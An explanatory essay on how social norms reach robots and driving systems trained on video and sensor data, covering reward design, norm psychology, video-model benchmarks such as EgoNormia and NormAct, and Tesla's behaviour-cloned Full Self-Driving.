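# How human norms get into agents trained mainly on video and sensor data

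## What norms are, and what an agent trained on video and sensors consists of

A norm is a standard of acceptable behaviour that people hold one another to, whether in written law or unwritten custom. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives as examples the rules about which side of the road to drive on and how loudly to talk to someone. It adds that children learn much of what they know about norms without being deliberately taught.

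Chatbots learn norms largely through language. Many robots, self-driving cars and planning systems instead learn from camera footage, sensor logs and trial and error, and for the most part nobody corrects them in words. People still expect them to give way to a pedestrian or avoid dripping on the furniture, so human judgement about acceptable behaviour has to get into these systems some other way. The possible ways depend on the components of the agent (a system that senses and acts).

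A household robot with a camera, motors and force sensors in its gripper might have to carry a full cup of water across a bedroom to the bedside table. An open laptop is on a desk in its direct path, and someone is asleep in the bed. Most people would want the robot to go around the desk, keep the cup level, move quietly and never swing the cup over the sleeper's face, but few would think to list all of that beforehand.

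### The parts of the agent

The robot's policy is the learned rule that turns sensor data, such as images and grip force, into motor commands. Some agents consist of little else. Others also have a world model, which learns to predict what the sensors will register next from what they have registered so far and the action the robot takes. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* describes the aim as keeping a coherent representation of an environment over time and predicting how it may change in response to action. With a world model, the robot can simulate ten paths past the desk before it moves.

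Predicting every pixel of the next camera image would waste most of the effort. Bariach, in *When AI & Human Worlds Collide*, an essay on world models, points out that a person can foresee a dropped cup breaking without picturing each shard. Many world models therefore work on a latent state, a compressed internal description of the scene. Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, write the prediction as a draw from a probability distribution, ŝ′ ~ p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a), where ŝ is the description an encoder network computes from the sensor readings, a is the action under consideration, and ŝ′ is the description one step later. For the cup, a useful ŝ would include the tilt, the water level and the distance to the laptop, but would not need to include the words "cup" or "laptop".

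World models of this kind can learn from unlabelled data. In self-supervised learning, an engineer hides part of a recording, say the next half second of video, has the model predict it from the rest, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. The recording itself supplies the right answer, so every hour of footage is usable. But training measures only how well the prediction matches what happened, so a clip in which the cup tips over the keyboard is as useful for training as one in which it arrives safely.

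Scores of good and bad come from separate functions. A reward function is a formula or trained network that scores how good a state or action is, and a cost function scores how bad it is. A robot's designer might give one point for a cup on the bedside table and assign a cost to water on the laptop. If the designer subtracts the cost from the reward, enough successful deliveries can outweigh a ruined laptop. A constraint prevents this because it is a condition the agent must meet no matter how much reward it loses, such as never passing the cup above the keyboard.

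All of these parts can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. If the robot learned in bright kitchens with ceramic mugs, its predictions may be wrong when it has to cross a dark bedroom with a paper cup that gives way under its grip. A learned reward function that has never scored such a scene may also be wrong. Norms often matter most in rare and unusual cases, which AI systems tend to lose first, according to Bariach's essay. One of its examples is a glass shattering as someone pours boiling tea.

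### One set of predictions, any set of preferences

The standard mathematical frame for such an agent is the Markov decision process, a list of five things: (S, A, P, r, γ).

- S is the set of states, here the possible arrangements of robot, cup, laptop and sleeper.
- A is the set of actions.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
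- γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value from a starting state s is the discounted reward it can expect to collect:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

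The best policy is the one with the highest value. Some versions drop the discount and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps.

P and r are separate entries in this list. A world model estimates P, and P places no restriction on r, so the same transition probabilities are compatible with any assignment of numbers to states and actions. In an example with invented numbers, the robot has three options, each ending in either a safe delivery or water spilled on the laptop. It can reach across the laptop (10 percent chance of a spill), go round the desk (1 percent), or turn its wrist over (a certain spill). Three designers score the outcomes differently. A careful one gives 1 for a delivery and −10 for a spill. A hurried one gives 1 for a delivery and 0 for a spill, and subtracts 0.2 for going round the desk. A malicious one gives 1 for a spill and 0 for a delivery.

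| Action | Chance of a spill | Careful scoring | Hurried scoring | Malicious scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach across the laptop | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Go round the desk | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Turn the wrist over | 1.00 | −10.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Each entry is an expected reward. For example, going round the desk under careful scoring gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89. The probabilities are the same for every designer, but each designer's robot acts differently because the scoring differs: the careful designer's goes round, the hurried designer's reaches across, and the malicious designer's pours. Better prediction would make the probabilities more accurate, but it could not determine which scoring to use. A robot with perfect foresight and the malicious scoring would be very good at destroying laptops.

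Researchers use this separation deliberately. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study an agent that explores without any reward and then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have picked. Their algorithm learns how to reach every state that can be reached with reasonable probability, gathers data there, estimates P from the data, and then plans for the reward function it is given. They prove that a single dataset is enough to find near-optimal policies for any number of reward functions. This takes more data than learning with a reward known in advance, because the number of exploration runs grows with the square of the number of states rather than in proportion to it.

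The theorem covers small, finite worlds with rewards between 0 and 1, and the proof sets aside states that no policy is likely to reach, since these can add little to the total reward. Setting them aside calls for some caution where norms are at stake. If a designer considers scalding a sleeping person ten thousand times worse than a late delivery, all other differences in reward must fit into a tiny part of the range. The near-optimality guarantee must then be much tighter to be meaningful, which requires more data.

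*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (2025) uses the same structure with a learned latent world model. The training data contain no reward information. In most of the tests, the agent is given a goal state afterwards, and the reward is 1 if the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. In the bedroom example, a path over the sleeper's face and a path round the foot of the bed would both earn a reward of 1, because both end with the cup on the table. Similarly, in the scheme Xing and colleagues describe, the world model only simulates candidate futures, and a separate critic evaluates them against a given goal.

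### What footage of people adds

Predicting people differs from predicting water because norms shape what people do. Someone who carries a full cup through a bedroom usually slows down, keeps away from the laptop and steps softly. A model that predicts such footage well may have to represent something very like the rule the person is following. Nothing in the psychology of norms rules this out for a system without language. Some researchers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that people learn norms by detecting statistical regularities in their group's behaviour. Others hold that a mind can store norms in forms unlike sentences. Bariach extends the point to reactions, arguing that to a machine learning system, a furrowed brow is a physical pattern that comes before some outcome, much as a tilt comes before a spill.

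An agent can represent a norm without being motivated to follow it. The same encyclopedia entry describes an influential model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that divides human norm psychology into two mechanisms. An acquisition mechanism detects cues that a norm exists, infers its content and passes it to an execution mechanism, which stores the norm, detects when it applies, and produces the motivation to comply and to punish violators. Sripada and Stich suggest that in people the motivation follows automatically once the norm is stored. A world model has at best a counterpart of the acquisition mechanism. It might predict very accurately that the sleeper will wake soaked and furious, but this prediction affects what the planner (the procedure that searches for the best sequence of actions) selects only if the reward, the cost or a constraint depends on it.

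An engineer can get norm-abiding action from prediction without a reward function by training a network to predict what a person would do next and sending that prediction straight to the motors. This method, called behaviour cloning, can teach a car to drive from recordings of human drivers. It is a widely used exception to the argument from the table. But it works because somebody decided that the people in the recordings were worth copying, and it copies only their conduct, which is one part of a norm.

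### What people do and what people approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do in a situation. It influences others by giving them evidence of what is probably sensible. An injunctive norm is what people think one ought to do, whether or not most do it. It influences others through the prospect of approval or disapproval.

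Their first experiment shows how much people's behaviour can differ from what they approve of. In a hospital parking garage with no bin, the researchers tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car and secretly watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. They sometimes littered the floor beforehand with wrappers, cups and old handbills, and sometimes cleared it. On the littered floor 41 percent of visitors dropped the handbill, compared with 11 percent on the clean one. When an accomplice drew attention to the floor by littering in front of them, the figures were 54 percent and 6 percent. Disapproval of littering was widespread in that society throughout the experiment. A camera above the littered floor would have recorded about four in ten drivers littering, and a world model could predict that behaviour correctly without representing any rule against it.

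FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering. In the 1990 study, people littered slightly less on a path with a single handbill than on a spotless one (10 percent against 18, a difference that could have been chance). But in the replication, even one piece of litter could lead people to drop their own.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines the two kinds of norm by what people believe. In her book *The Rules We Live By* (2006), a descriptive norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it if they believe enough others do. A social norm, in her terms, also requires people to believe that enough others expect them to follow the rule and are perhaps ready to punish those who don't. This belief, called a normative expectation, is the counterpart of Cialdini's injunctive norm. In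 her example, casual Fridays at an office are a fashion that anyone may ignore, while a street gang's dress code can signal loyalty, and members punish whoever breaks it. Photographs of both groups would show people dressed alike.

Prohibitions are even harder to see. Bicchieri notes that when one is in force, observers mostly see nothing, and they cannot tell whether an act is missing because people forbid it or for some other reason. In a thousand hours of household video, no one pours water into a laptop or balances a cup on a lampshade, but only the first absence reflects much of a norm. She also cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. The norm of returning favours governed what they did, but footage would have shown hardly any favours.

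Whether descriptive or injunctive norms influence behaviour more seems to depend on the setting. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) used the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to split a sum of money with another. They told players what earlier players had done and what those players thought one ought to do. When the two conflicted, beliefs about what others did predicted the split, and beliefs about what others approved of had no significant further effect. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* found that the injunctive norm had the more general effect on littering. Reminding people of it reduced littering in both clean and dirty places, even when they were no longer where they had received the reminder. The descriptive norm's effect was much less general. This is a reason to want a robot that moves from home to home to learn the injunctive norm,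 but the dictator game results give reason to doubt that recordings of behaviour alone will supply it.

### Channels that do not need words

Developers can state an injunctive norm for a chatbot in a sentence. They write principles for the model to train on, and people or other models rate its answers against them. A rule like "Don't carry drinks over electronics" covers a laptop, and also a tablet, even if nobody thought of tablets when writing it. When the feedback is not in words, norms can still reach an agent through six main channels.

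- People choose which recordings to train on. A demonstration is a recording of a person, or of a robot that a person steers, doing the task. A policy can copy it, or a program can work backwards from it to the aims and prohibitions that would explain it. Unsorted recordings carry descriptive norms. Throwing out the clips with spills adds a judgement about what ought to happen.
- People compare. They watch two short clips of the robot's behaviour and pick the better one, and a network learns a reward function from many such choices. They can disapprove of a swing over the sleeper's face without having thought of it in advance.
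- A person standing next to the robot can correct it, by pushing the arm away from the laptop or by taking over the controls. The push shows a direction and a moment. The reason for it the robot has to infer.
- A cost signal reports harm as a number during training, for instance each time water lands on the desk, and the designer sets a limit on the total. Somebody has to decide beforehand which events count and how much of them is tolerable.
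- Failure labels mark recorded states as failures, such as a cup already past the point of tipping. From these labels a safety filter can learn when to replace the policy's action, before the failure becomes unavoidable.
- An agent that plans with a world model needs an objective, the score by which it ranks simulated futures. A designer can write norms into it directly, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed building some of its terms in permanently. If the objective mentions only the cup's final position, the laptop and the sleeper count for nothing.

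## Tests of whether models that understand physical scenes also understand social norms

A model that learns to predict footage of people may pick up some of the norms they follow. Researchers can test for this, but the results are less clear-cut than in tests of physical understanding, where the right answer is the same for everyone.

### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists use violation-of-expectation tests to study what infants know about objects. They show an infant two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and time how long the infant looks at each. If the infant looks longer at the impossible scene, they infer that the infant expected something else. The test suits models that predict video, because prediction error can replace looking time.

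Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, a self-supervised video model from Meta that predicts the latent state of the hidden part of a clip and not its pixels. In the test, the model receives some frames and predicts the latent state of the frames that follow. The researchers then compute

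surprise at time t = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖

where ẑₜ is the prediction, zₜ is the latent state that the model's encoder computes from the frames that actually came, and the bars stand for the distance between them. In a typical pair of clips a ball rolls behind a screen, and in one of the two it never comes out. The model scores a point if the clip with the missing ball produces more surprise. Guessing would give 50 percent.

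V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip 98 percent of the time on IntPhys, an older set of simple scenes. Its accuracy was 66 percent on another set, GRASP, and 62 percent on a third, InfLevel-lab. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video beat chance on IntPhys. Results varied by type of event. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA was right about unsupported objects 98 percent of the time, against 58 percent for networks with random, untrained weights, but it did not significantly beat the untrained networks on collisions, solidity or changes of colour. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only marginally better than untrained networks overall. So did two vision-language models (models trained on images and text that can answer questions about video), which had to name the impossible clip in words. *Rethinking JEPA* (2025) reports the same effect for a video model with a different training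 procedure, so it does not seem peculiar to V-JEPA.

The 98 percent result seems to have depended largely on how simple the scenes were. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,416 clips that are more realistic and in which obstacles or camera movements hide objects for longer. The clips come in sets of four. In one set, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or has a brick across it, and the ball either rolls straight on or changes course. It is physically possible for the ball to roll straight on only if the path is clear, and to change course only if the brick is there. A model therefore cannot do well just by rating one motion as less likely than the other.

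People judged 96 percent of these clips correctly, while V-JEPA scored 54 percent. Its successor V-JEPA 2, which can also plan a robot's movements, scored 57.5 percent. The best vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6 percent. The model scores are slightly inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

*Probing Where Surprise Happens* (November 2026) points out that evaluators usually combine surprise over large parts of a scene or long stretches of time, so a high score may come from something other than the violation. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (November 2026) trains simple classifiers on V-JEPA 2's latent states instead of using surprise scores. The classifiers distinguished possible from impossible IntPhys 2 clips only about 58 percent of the time, so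 the surprise formula is probably not the only reason for the low scores.

The method would be difficult to apply to norms even with a much better model. In natural video no ball passes through a brick, so prediction error should be large if one does. But people break norms all the time. When four in ten visitors drop their handbills on a littered garage floor, a good predictor will show little error for littering, and more for someone harmlessly walking backwards to the car. Prediction error depends on how rare an act is, which is at most the descriptive side of a norm. To test the injunctive side, researchers have to compare a model's output with human judgements.

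### Reading an interaction between two people

To avoid barging between two people in conversation, a robot first has to detect that they are talking. In 2025 Kathy Garcia, Leyla Isik and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested more than 350 image, video and language models on such judgements, Popular Science reported in *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues*. Volunteers watched three-second clips of two people and rated them from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the bodies faced each other and whether the exchange seemed positive. The volunteers largely agreed with one another. When the models had to predict the ratings, no type of model matched the volunteers' consistency.

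Language models generally did better than the image and video models, but they had the advantage of working from captions written by people. A caption that describes two friends arguing already contains most of the social information that an image or video model has to infer from the scene. Most of the models tested were also open, and some were several years old, so the study doesn't establish a limit on what a newer video model could learn.

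A follow-up, *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025), suggests a likely cause. People seem to judge such scenes from gaze, physical contact and the position of bodies in three dimensions, and most vision networks, including self-supervised ones, do not capture this information well. If a robot's latent state leaves out whether two people are facing each other, a reward function or constraint computed from that state cannot penalise the robot for walking between them.

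### Choosing what to do next: EgoNormia

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests norms directly, with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips from Ego4D, a collection of videos recorded with wearable cameras. In one clip, somebody's boot is stuck in mud. The camera wearer could step in and help pull, keep a distance and offer encouragement, move to dry ground and let the other person hold on, or find another route. A fifth option is "none of the above". The answer marked correct is to move to dry ground, because the wearer can then help without getting stuck too. The model picks an option, then picks the best of five reasons for its choice, and separately marks every sensible option.

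The questions cover seven categories of norm:

- safety
- privacy
- proxemics, meaning how much distance to keep
- politeness
- cooperation
- coordination and proactivity
- communication and legibility, meaning behaviour that makes one's intentions easy to read.

Many questions set these against each other, as the mud does with cooperation and safety.

The researchers sampled clips from many combinations of setting and activity. For each clip, a vision-language model proposed one fitting action with a reason, and three wrong ones that it produced by altering details of the situation. A wrong option is often what would be proper in a slightly different scene. Language models then filtered out senseless answers and questions that a model could solve without seeing the clip. Two people checked each remaining question and supplied the right answer where it was missing, and the researchers settled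 disagreements. This process removed about 58 percent of the initial items. For a "verified" subset of 200 questions, five people had to agree.

People got both the action and the reason right 92.4 percent of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 53.9 percent on the full set and 64.7 percent on the verified subset. (The conference's online listing gives 58 percent for the subset, but the paper's own results give 64.7.) Picking the same option every time would score 25.3 percent. The human score of 100 percent on the subset means little because the subset includes only questions with unanimous agreement.

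It is hard to tell how much of the models' scores comes from video. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 27.8 percent without the clips, so it clearly needed information about the scene. But the filter had already removed questions that text alone could answer, and a model can use the video to identify what is happening, then use patterns learned from text to judge what is proper. Given only written descriptions of the scenes, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 41.5 percent, slightly more than GPT-4o did with the video (39.8 percent).

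Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores on both tests also suggest that its answers about norms depend little on physical understanding. It scored 6 points above guessing on IntPhys 2 and 50.3 percent on EgoNormia, about twice what it would get by always giving the same answer. The tests differ too much in format for a close comparison, but a model can evidently choose acceptable behaviour fairly often while being only slightly better than chance at detecting impossible events, such as a ball passing through a brick. V-JEPA cannot be used to test whether good physical prediction brings an understanding of norms, because it has no language ability and so cannot take EgoNormia.

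Rezaei and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on 100 questions. They attributed more than 70 percent of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than 25 percent to misreading the scene. Giving GPT-4o the five most relevant examples from other EgoNormia questions raised its score on questions it had not seen from 39.8 to 49.2 percent.

All the annotators were from the United States. The researchers say the benchmark records what people consider appropriate without prescribing it, and they warn that norms differ between cultures. A model could lose points for an answer that would be good manners elsewhere. A perfect score would show agreement with these annotators, which is more useful for a robot in an American home than for one in Japan.

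These results are for models from early 2025, and newer scores are hard to compare with them. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 EgoNormia questions with other people in view, and the model chose the right action 66.9 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 61.4 percent on the action alone. However, GPT-4o scored 56.7 percent on the 543 questions and only 45.1 percent on the original full set, so the newer version of the test was apparently easier, and the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash may be small.

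### Copying whoever is in view

Jung and colleagues then replaced only the "none of the above" option, using an action that someone else in the clip was performing. Gemini 3 Flash chose that action 51.6 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell to 32.4 percent. When the replacement came from an unrelated video, accuracy was still 62.6 percent, so the model tended to pick actions that someone in the clip was visibly performing.

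EgoGapBench measures this tendency with 1,000 questions about ordinary photographs. The model has to imagine standing where the camera is, and the photographs show roles that only one person can fill at a time. In a baseball scene viewed from behind home plate, the right answer is to lean forward as the umpire. Holding the bat ready is wrong because the game already has a batter. A person who answered 200 of the questions scored 94.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 39.2 percent. GPT-5.4 was right 94.3 percent of the time when the proper response was passive, such as watching, but only 50.9 percent when it was active. Explicitly telling models not to choose another person's action helped, but they still scored far below the person.

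The test is more about roles and physical position than manners, but many norms depend on roles. For example, a care robot that has watched a nurse give injections should not conclude that it ought to give one. More first-person data did not fix the problem by itself. When Jung and colleagues tuned five open models on an existing set of first-person instruction data, average accuracy dropped from 29.9 to 18.2 percent, while the models' understanding of first-person scenes hardly changed. The researchers suspect that visible hands and feet in such data reveal the answer, so a model never has to work out whose position it is in. Training on examples built like the test raised one model's accuracy, that of Qwen3.5, from 29.0 to 75.2 percent.

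### Following a norm that nobody mentions

Multiple-choice tests help the model by including the right answer among the options. *NoRA* (2026) instead asks 12 vision-language models to propose the next action themselves and, in one condition, to give the facts and reasons that support it. A model that can name the proper action when asked may still not take it while working on another task.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator. A planner receives a first-person image and an ordinary goal, and outputs a sequence of high-level actions. Each of the 550 scenarios allows at least two ways of reaching the goal, one of which breaks a norm that the instruction does not include. To reach a place across the road, for instance, the planner can walk straight across or use the crosswalk. The eleven types of task also include waiting in a queue, turning off a tap, washing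 a used dish and staying out of private rooms. One program checks whether the plan reaches the goal, and another checks whether it follows the norm along the way.

The planners were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each tried every scenario three times, once with no hint, once with a broad hint such as "traffic rules", and once with the exact rule.

| Hint | Reached the goal and followed the norm | Followed the norm |
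|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 24.7% |
| Broad category | 34.5% | 43.9% |
| Exact rule | 50.6% | 63.8% |

Without a hint, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, and the most common outcome was a plan that reached it while breaking the norm. Compliance with the norm against entering private rooms was 0.7 percent without a hint and 71.3 percent when the rule was stated. So the planners could often comply but mostly did not unless prompted. But as the hints became more explicit, a growing share of trials failed because the planner sacrificed either the norm or the goal to satisfy the other.

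Zhao and colleagues then tried other kinds of help on Gemini 3 Pro, which followed the norm 21.6 percent of the time without any help. Supplying general norms from a database of 150,000 entries raised compliance only to 24.5 percent. A written description of the relevant objects and their positions, with no norm in it, raised it to 67.1 percent.

This may be compatible with the error analysis in EgoNormia, which attributed errors to judgement rather than perception, although the two findings seem to conflict. A person wrote those descriptions and decided which facts to include. Mentioning that a door leads to somebody's bedroom already hints that the bedroom matters. The planner may have detected the door and failed only to treat it as relevant. The researchers also trained a small vision-language model to write similar hints from the image, including a guess at the norm, and these hints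 brought compliance to 50.2 percent. People also wrote that model's training targets, or at least screened them.

Some of the low scores depend on which behavior the test counts as correct. Without a hint, no planner washed a used dish or returned a shared object in the way the test required, although they reached the stated goal in more than 60 percent of those trials. Many people would want a robot to wash up unasked, but others might prefer one that does only what they requested. Zhao and colleagues say the norms they tested are not culturally universal. The scenes are also synthetic and short, and the planners never had to control a motor.

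### Norms that no text could have taught

All the norms in EgoNormia and NormAct are familiar, so a model could have read about them. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 50 invented, arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by or how to form a zigzag queue. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simple grid world, such as a café, with six to ten characters in total. A red X appears on anyone who breaks the hidden norm. The newcomer must then use what it has worked out to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

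Claude Opus 5 did both in 55.3 percent of test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent. When told the norm, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 90.7 percent of the time, so the hard part was learning the norm. The human success rate was 88 percent, counting only the best participant for each norm.

The models learned mainly from their own penalties, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that moving close to a member of another group was forbidden. It kept this belief while other characters made 173 such moves without penalty, and gave it up only after receiving a penalty itself. This suggests that recordings may teach norms poorly, since most show people complying and contain no penalties for the viewer.

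Li and colleagues also trained agents from scratch without any language, for a million steps per norm. Two versions succeeded in 8.0 and 12.7 percent of episodes. Both rarely finished the task, but one completed every task when the researchers removed the penalties for collisions and broken norms. The low scores may therefore reflect how hard it is to learn a task under frequent penalties, and they are weak evidence about whether norms require language. The agents did best on norms about where one may go, with 33 and 44 percent success. When the same norm applied in a room with a different layout, both fell to 8 percent, which would be expected if they had memorised which squares to avoid instead of learning the rule.

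## A car that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers

The models in NormGym learned almost nothing from watching others comply with norms, but Tesla trains a commercial product largely on recordings of human drivers. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways while a person in the driver's seat supervises. Up to version 11, engineers wrote much of the code that decided what the car did. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced that code for city driving with a single neural network that turns camera images into driving commands. According to Tesla's release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

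Tesla's *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators, describes a network that learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans". Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has said that the network can also produce some output in words to show its reasoning. But it learns to drive from examples made up of video, other sensor readings and the driver's actions.

### Copying the driver's actions

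The basic method is behaviour cloning. Each training example pairs what the sensors recorded at one moment, oᵢ, with what the driver did at that moment, aᵢ, such as a steering angle and a speed. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the average squared error over all N examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π_θ(oᵢ) is the action the network outputs. If the network instead outputs a probability for each possible action, the loss is the average of −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which falls as the network gives more probability to what the driver did. Neither formula has a term for collisions, pedestrians or the law, so anything the network learns about these has to come from the drivers' actions.

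The recordings cover only the situations that human drivers got into. Good drivers stay near the middle of their lane, so few clips show the view from a car drifting towards the kerb. If the network steers slightly wrong, the next image is a little unlike anything in its training data, its next action is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. This mismatch between the training data and what the network encounters on the road is called distribution shift, and here the network's own mistakes cause it.

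Ross and Bagnell put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the demonstrator would have met. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of the drive. The square comes from a worst case in which the car never recovers. The chance that the first mistake happens at any given step is at most ε, and from then on the car pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding this up over the drive gives ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT(T + 1)/2, which is no more than T²ε.

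For a ten-minute drive with one decision a second, T is 600. If the policy makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions and always recovers by the next decision, it spends an expected 0.06 seconds in error. If it never recovers, it spends about 18 seconds. For a twenty-minute drive, these times rise to 0.12 and 72 seconds, so doubling the length of the drive quadruples the expected time in error when the policy never recovers.

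The bound is pessimistic partly because real cars recover from many small errors. Foster, Block and Misra also prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that with the logarithmic loss, the error need not grow with the length of the task if certain conditions hold, including a cap on the total penalty.

The standard remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. An engineer trains a policy on demonstrations and then lets that policy drive. An expert labels each situation the policy got into with the action the expert would have taken. The engineer adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy, and repeats. The extra cost now grows in proportion to T times the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert drives from there on. In a kart-racing video game, a policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off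 the track however many laps it was trained on, because the laps were all alike. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

Letting a half-trained policy drive a real car is dangerous, so engineers have looked for substitutes. A 2016 NVIDIA paper describes a car that learned to steer from camera images. The researchers added cameras to the left and right of the central one, treated the side views as what the car would see if it had drifted, and labelled them with the steering that would bring it back. A driver who takes over from FSD provides similar data, because the recording shows what a person did in a situation the policy created.

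The policy still learns the expert's habits. If the expert rolls through stop signs, DAgger will train the car to do so more reliably.

### Waymo's early doubts about imitation

Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, found the limits of pure copying before Tesla adopted it for customers. In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale reported that 30 million examples were not enough for a policy to handle complex driving, even when a separate perception system identified the objects around the car. They got better results by disturbing the recorded paths, so that the network had to learn to return to the originals, and by adding penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

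*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning in a simulator. The researchers trained the driving model on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving and sorted the test situations by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well on easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. On the hardest ones, the combined method cut failures by more than 38 percent.

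The reward was a simple formula that penalised colliding and leaving the road, because people had judged these events to be bad. The car still had to learn nearly everything that makes driving polite or lawful, such as waiting one's turn at a junction, from the recordings. That made sense for a paper about robustness, but it means the 38 percent reduction in failures shows little about norms other than avoiding crashes.

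### One stop sign and the choice of clips

To see how norms get into a cloned policy, suppose that 90 percent of recorded drivers roll past a stop sign at 8 km/h and 10 percent stop. (The shares are invented.) The scenes look alike, so the network has nothing to tell it which kind of driver it is copying. Under squared error, predicting a speed p costs on average

0.9(8 − p)² + 0.1p²

which is smallest at p = 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2 km/h. No driver in the recordings crossed the line at that speed. Here the average is only odd, but elsewhere it can be disastrous. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path goes straight into it.

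A network that outputs a probability for each action avoids the averaging and learns 0.9 for rolling and 0.1 for stopping. The car then stops one time in ten if it picks its action at random according to these probabilities, but never if it always takes the most probable action.

If the same network is trained with the same loss on only the clips in which the driver stops, it stops every time. The norm came from somebody's decision to discard the other nine-tenths of the recordings, since the architecture is the same and nobody gave the network a rule about stop signs.

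Keeping all the clips but giving more weight to the stoppers is a weaker form of the same choice. The squared-error prediction falls to 1 km/h only when the stoppers make up 87.5 percent of the weighted data, which requires each of their clips to count 63 times as much as a clip of someone rolling through.

Developers also have to select clips for each norm separately. A driver who stops fully at every sign may drive much too fast on the next street, and a filter that checks only for full stops will keep that clip.

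Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) describes how Tesla chose clips for the system that became version 12. Dhaval Shroff, an engineer on the project, told Isaacson that the team used data only from people who had handled a situation well. Human labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded videos from customers' cars. Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

That is an injunctive standard, but it mainly reflects what passengers approve of. A passenger notices harsh braking and might well take a star off the rating for it. Fewer passengers would object to driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, and pedestrians can't rate the driver.

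In Europe, Tesla also chose the drivers before recording them. Trained operators driving by hand had collected about 2 million miles of what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data by the time of the *Article 39* file. Germany, the United Kingdom and France supplied the most. The file gives figures for eight countries, and Belgium is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

### A rolling stop that engineers wrote by hand

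Tesla cars had rolled through stop signs before version 12, for a different reason. An earlier version of the software had a "rolling stop" feature, which led the company to recall 53,822 vehicles in early 2022. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the feature let a car cross an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It worked only if the owner had switched it on, the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

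These conditions describe fairly carefully when many drivers think a rolling stop is harmless. Engineers had coded a descriptive norm that conflicted with the law. Because the norm was written in code, the regulator could learn exactly what the car would do, and Tesla could disable the feature with a software update.

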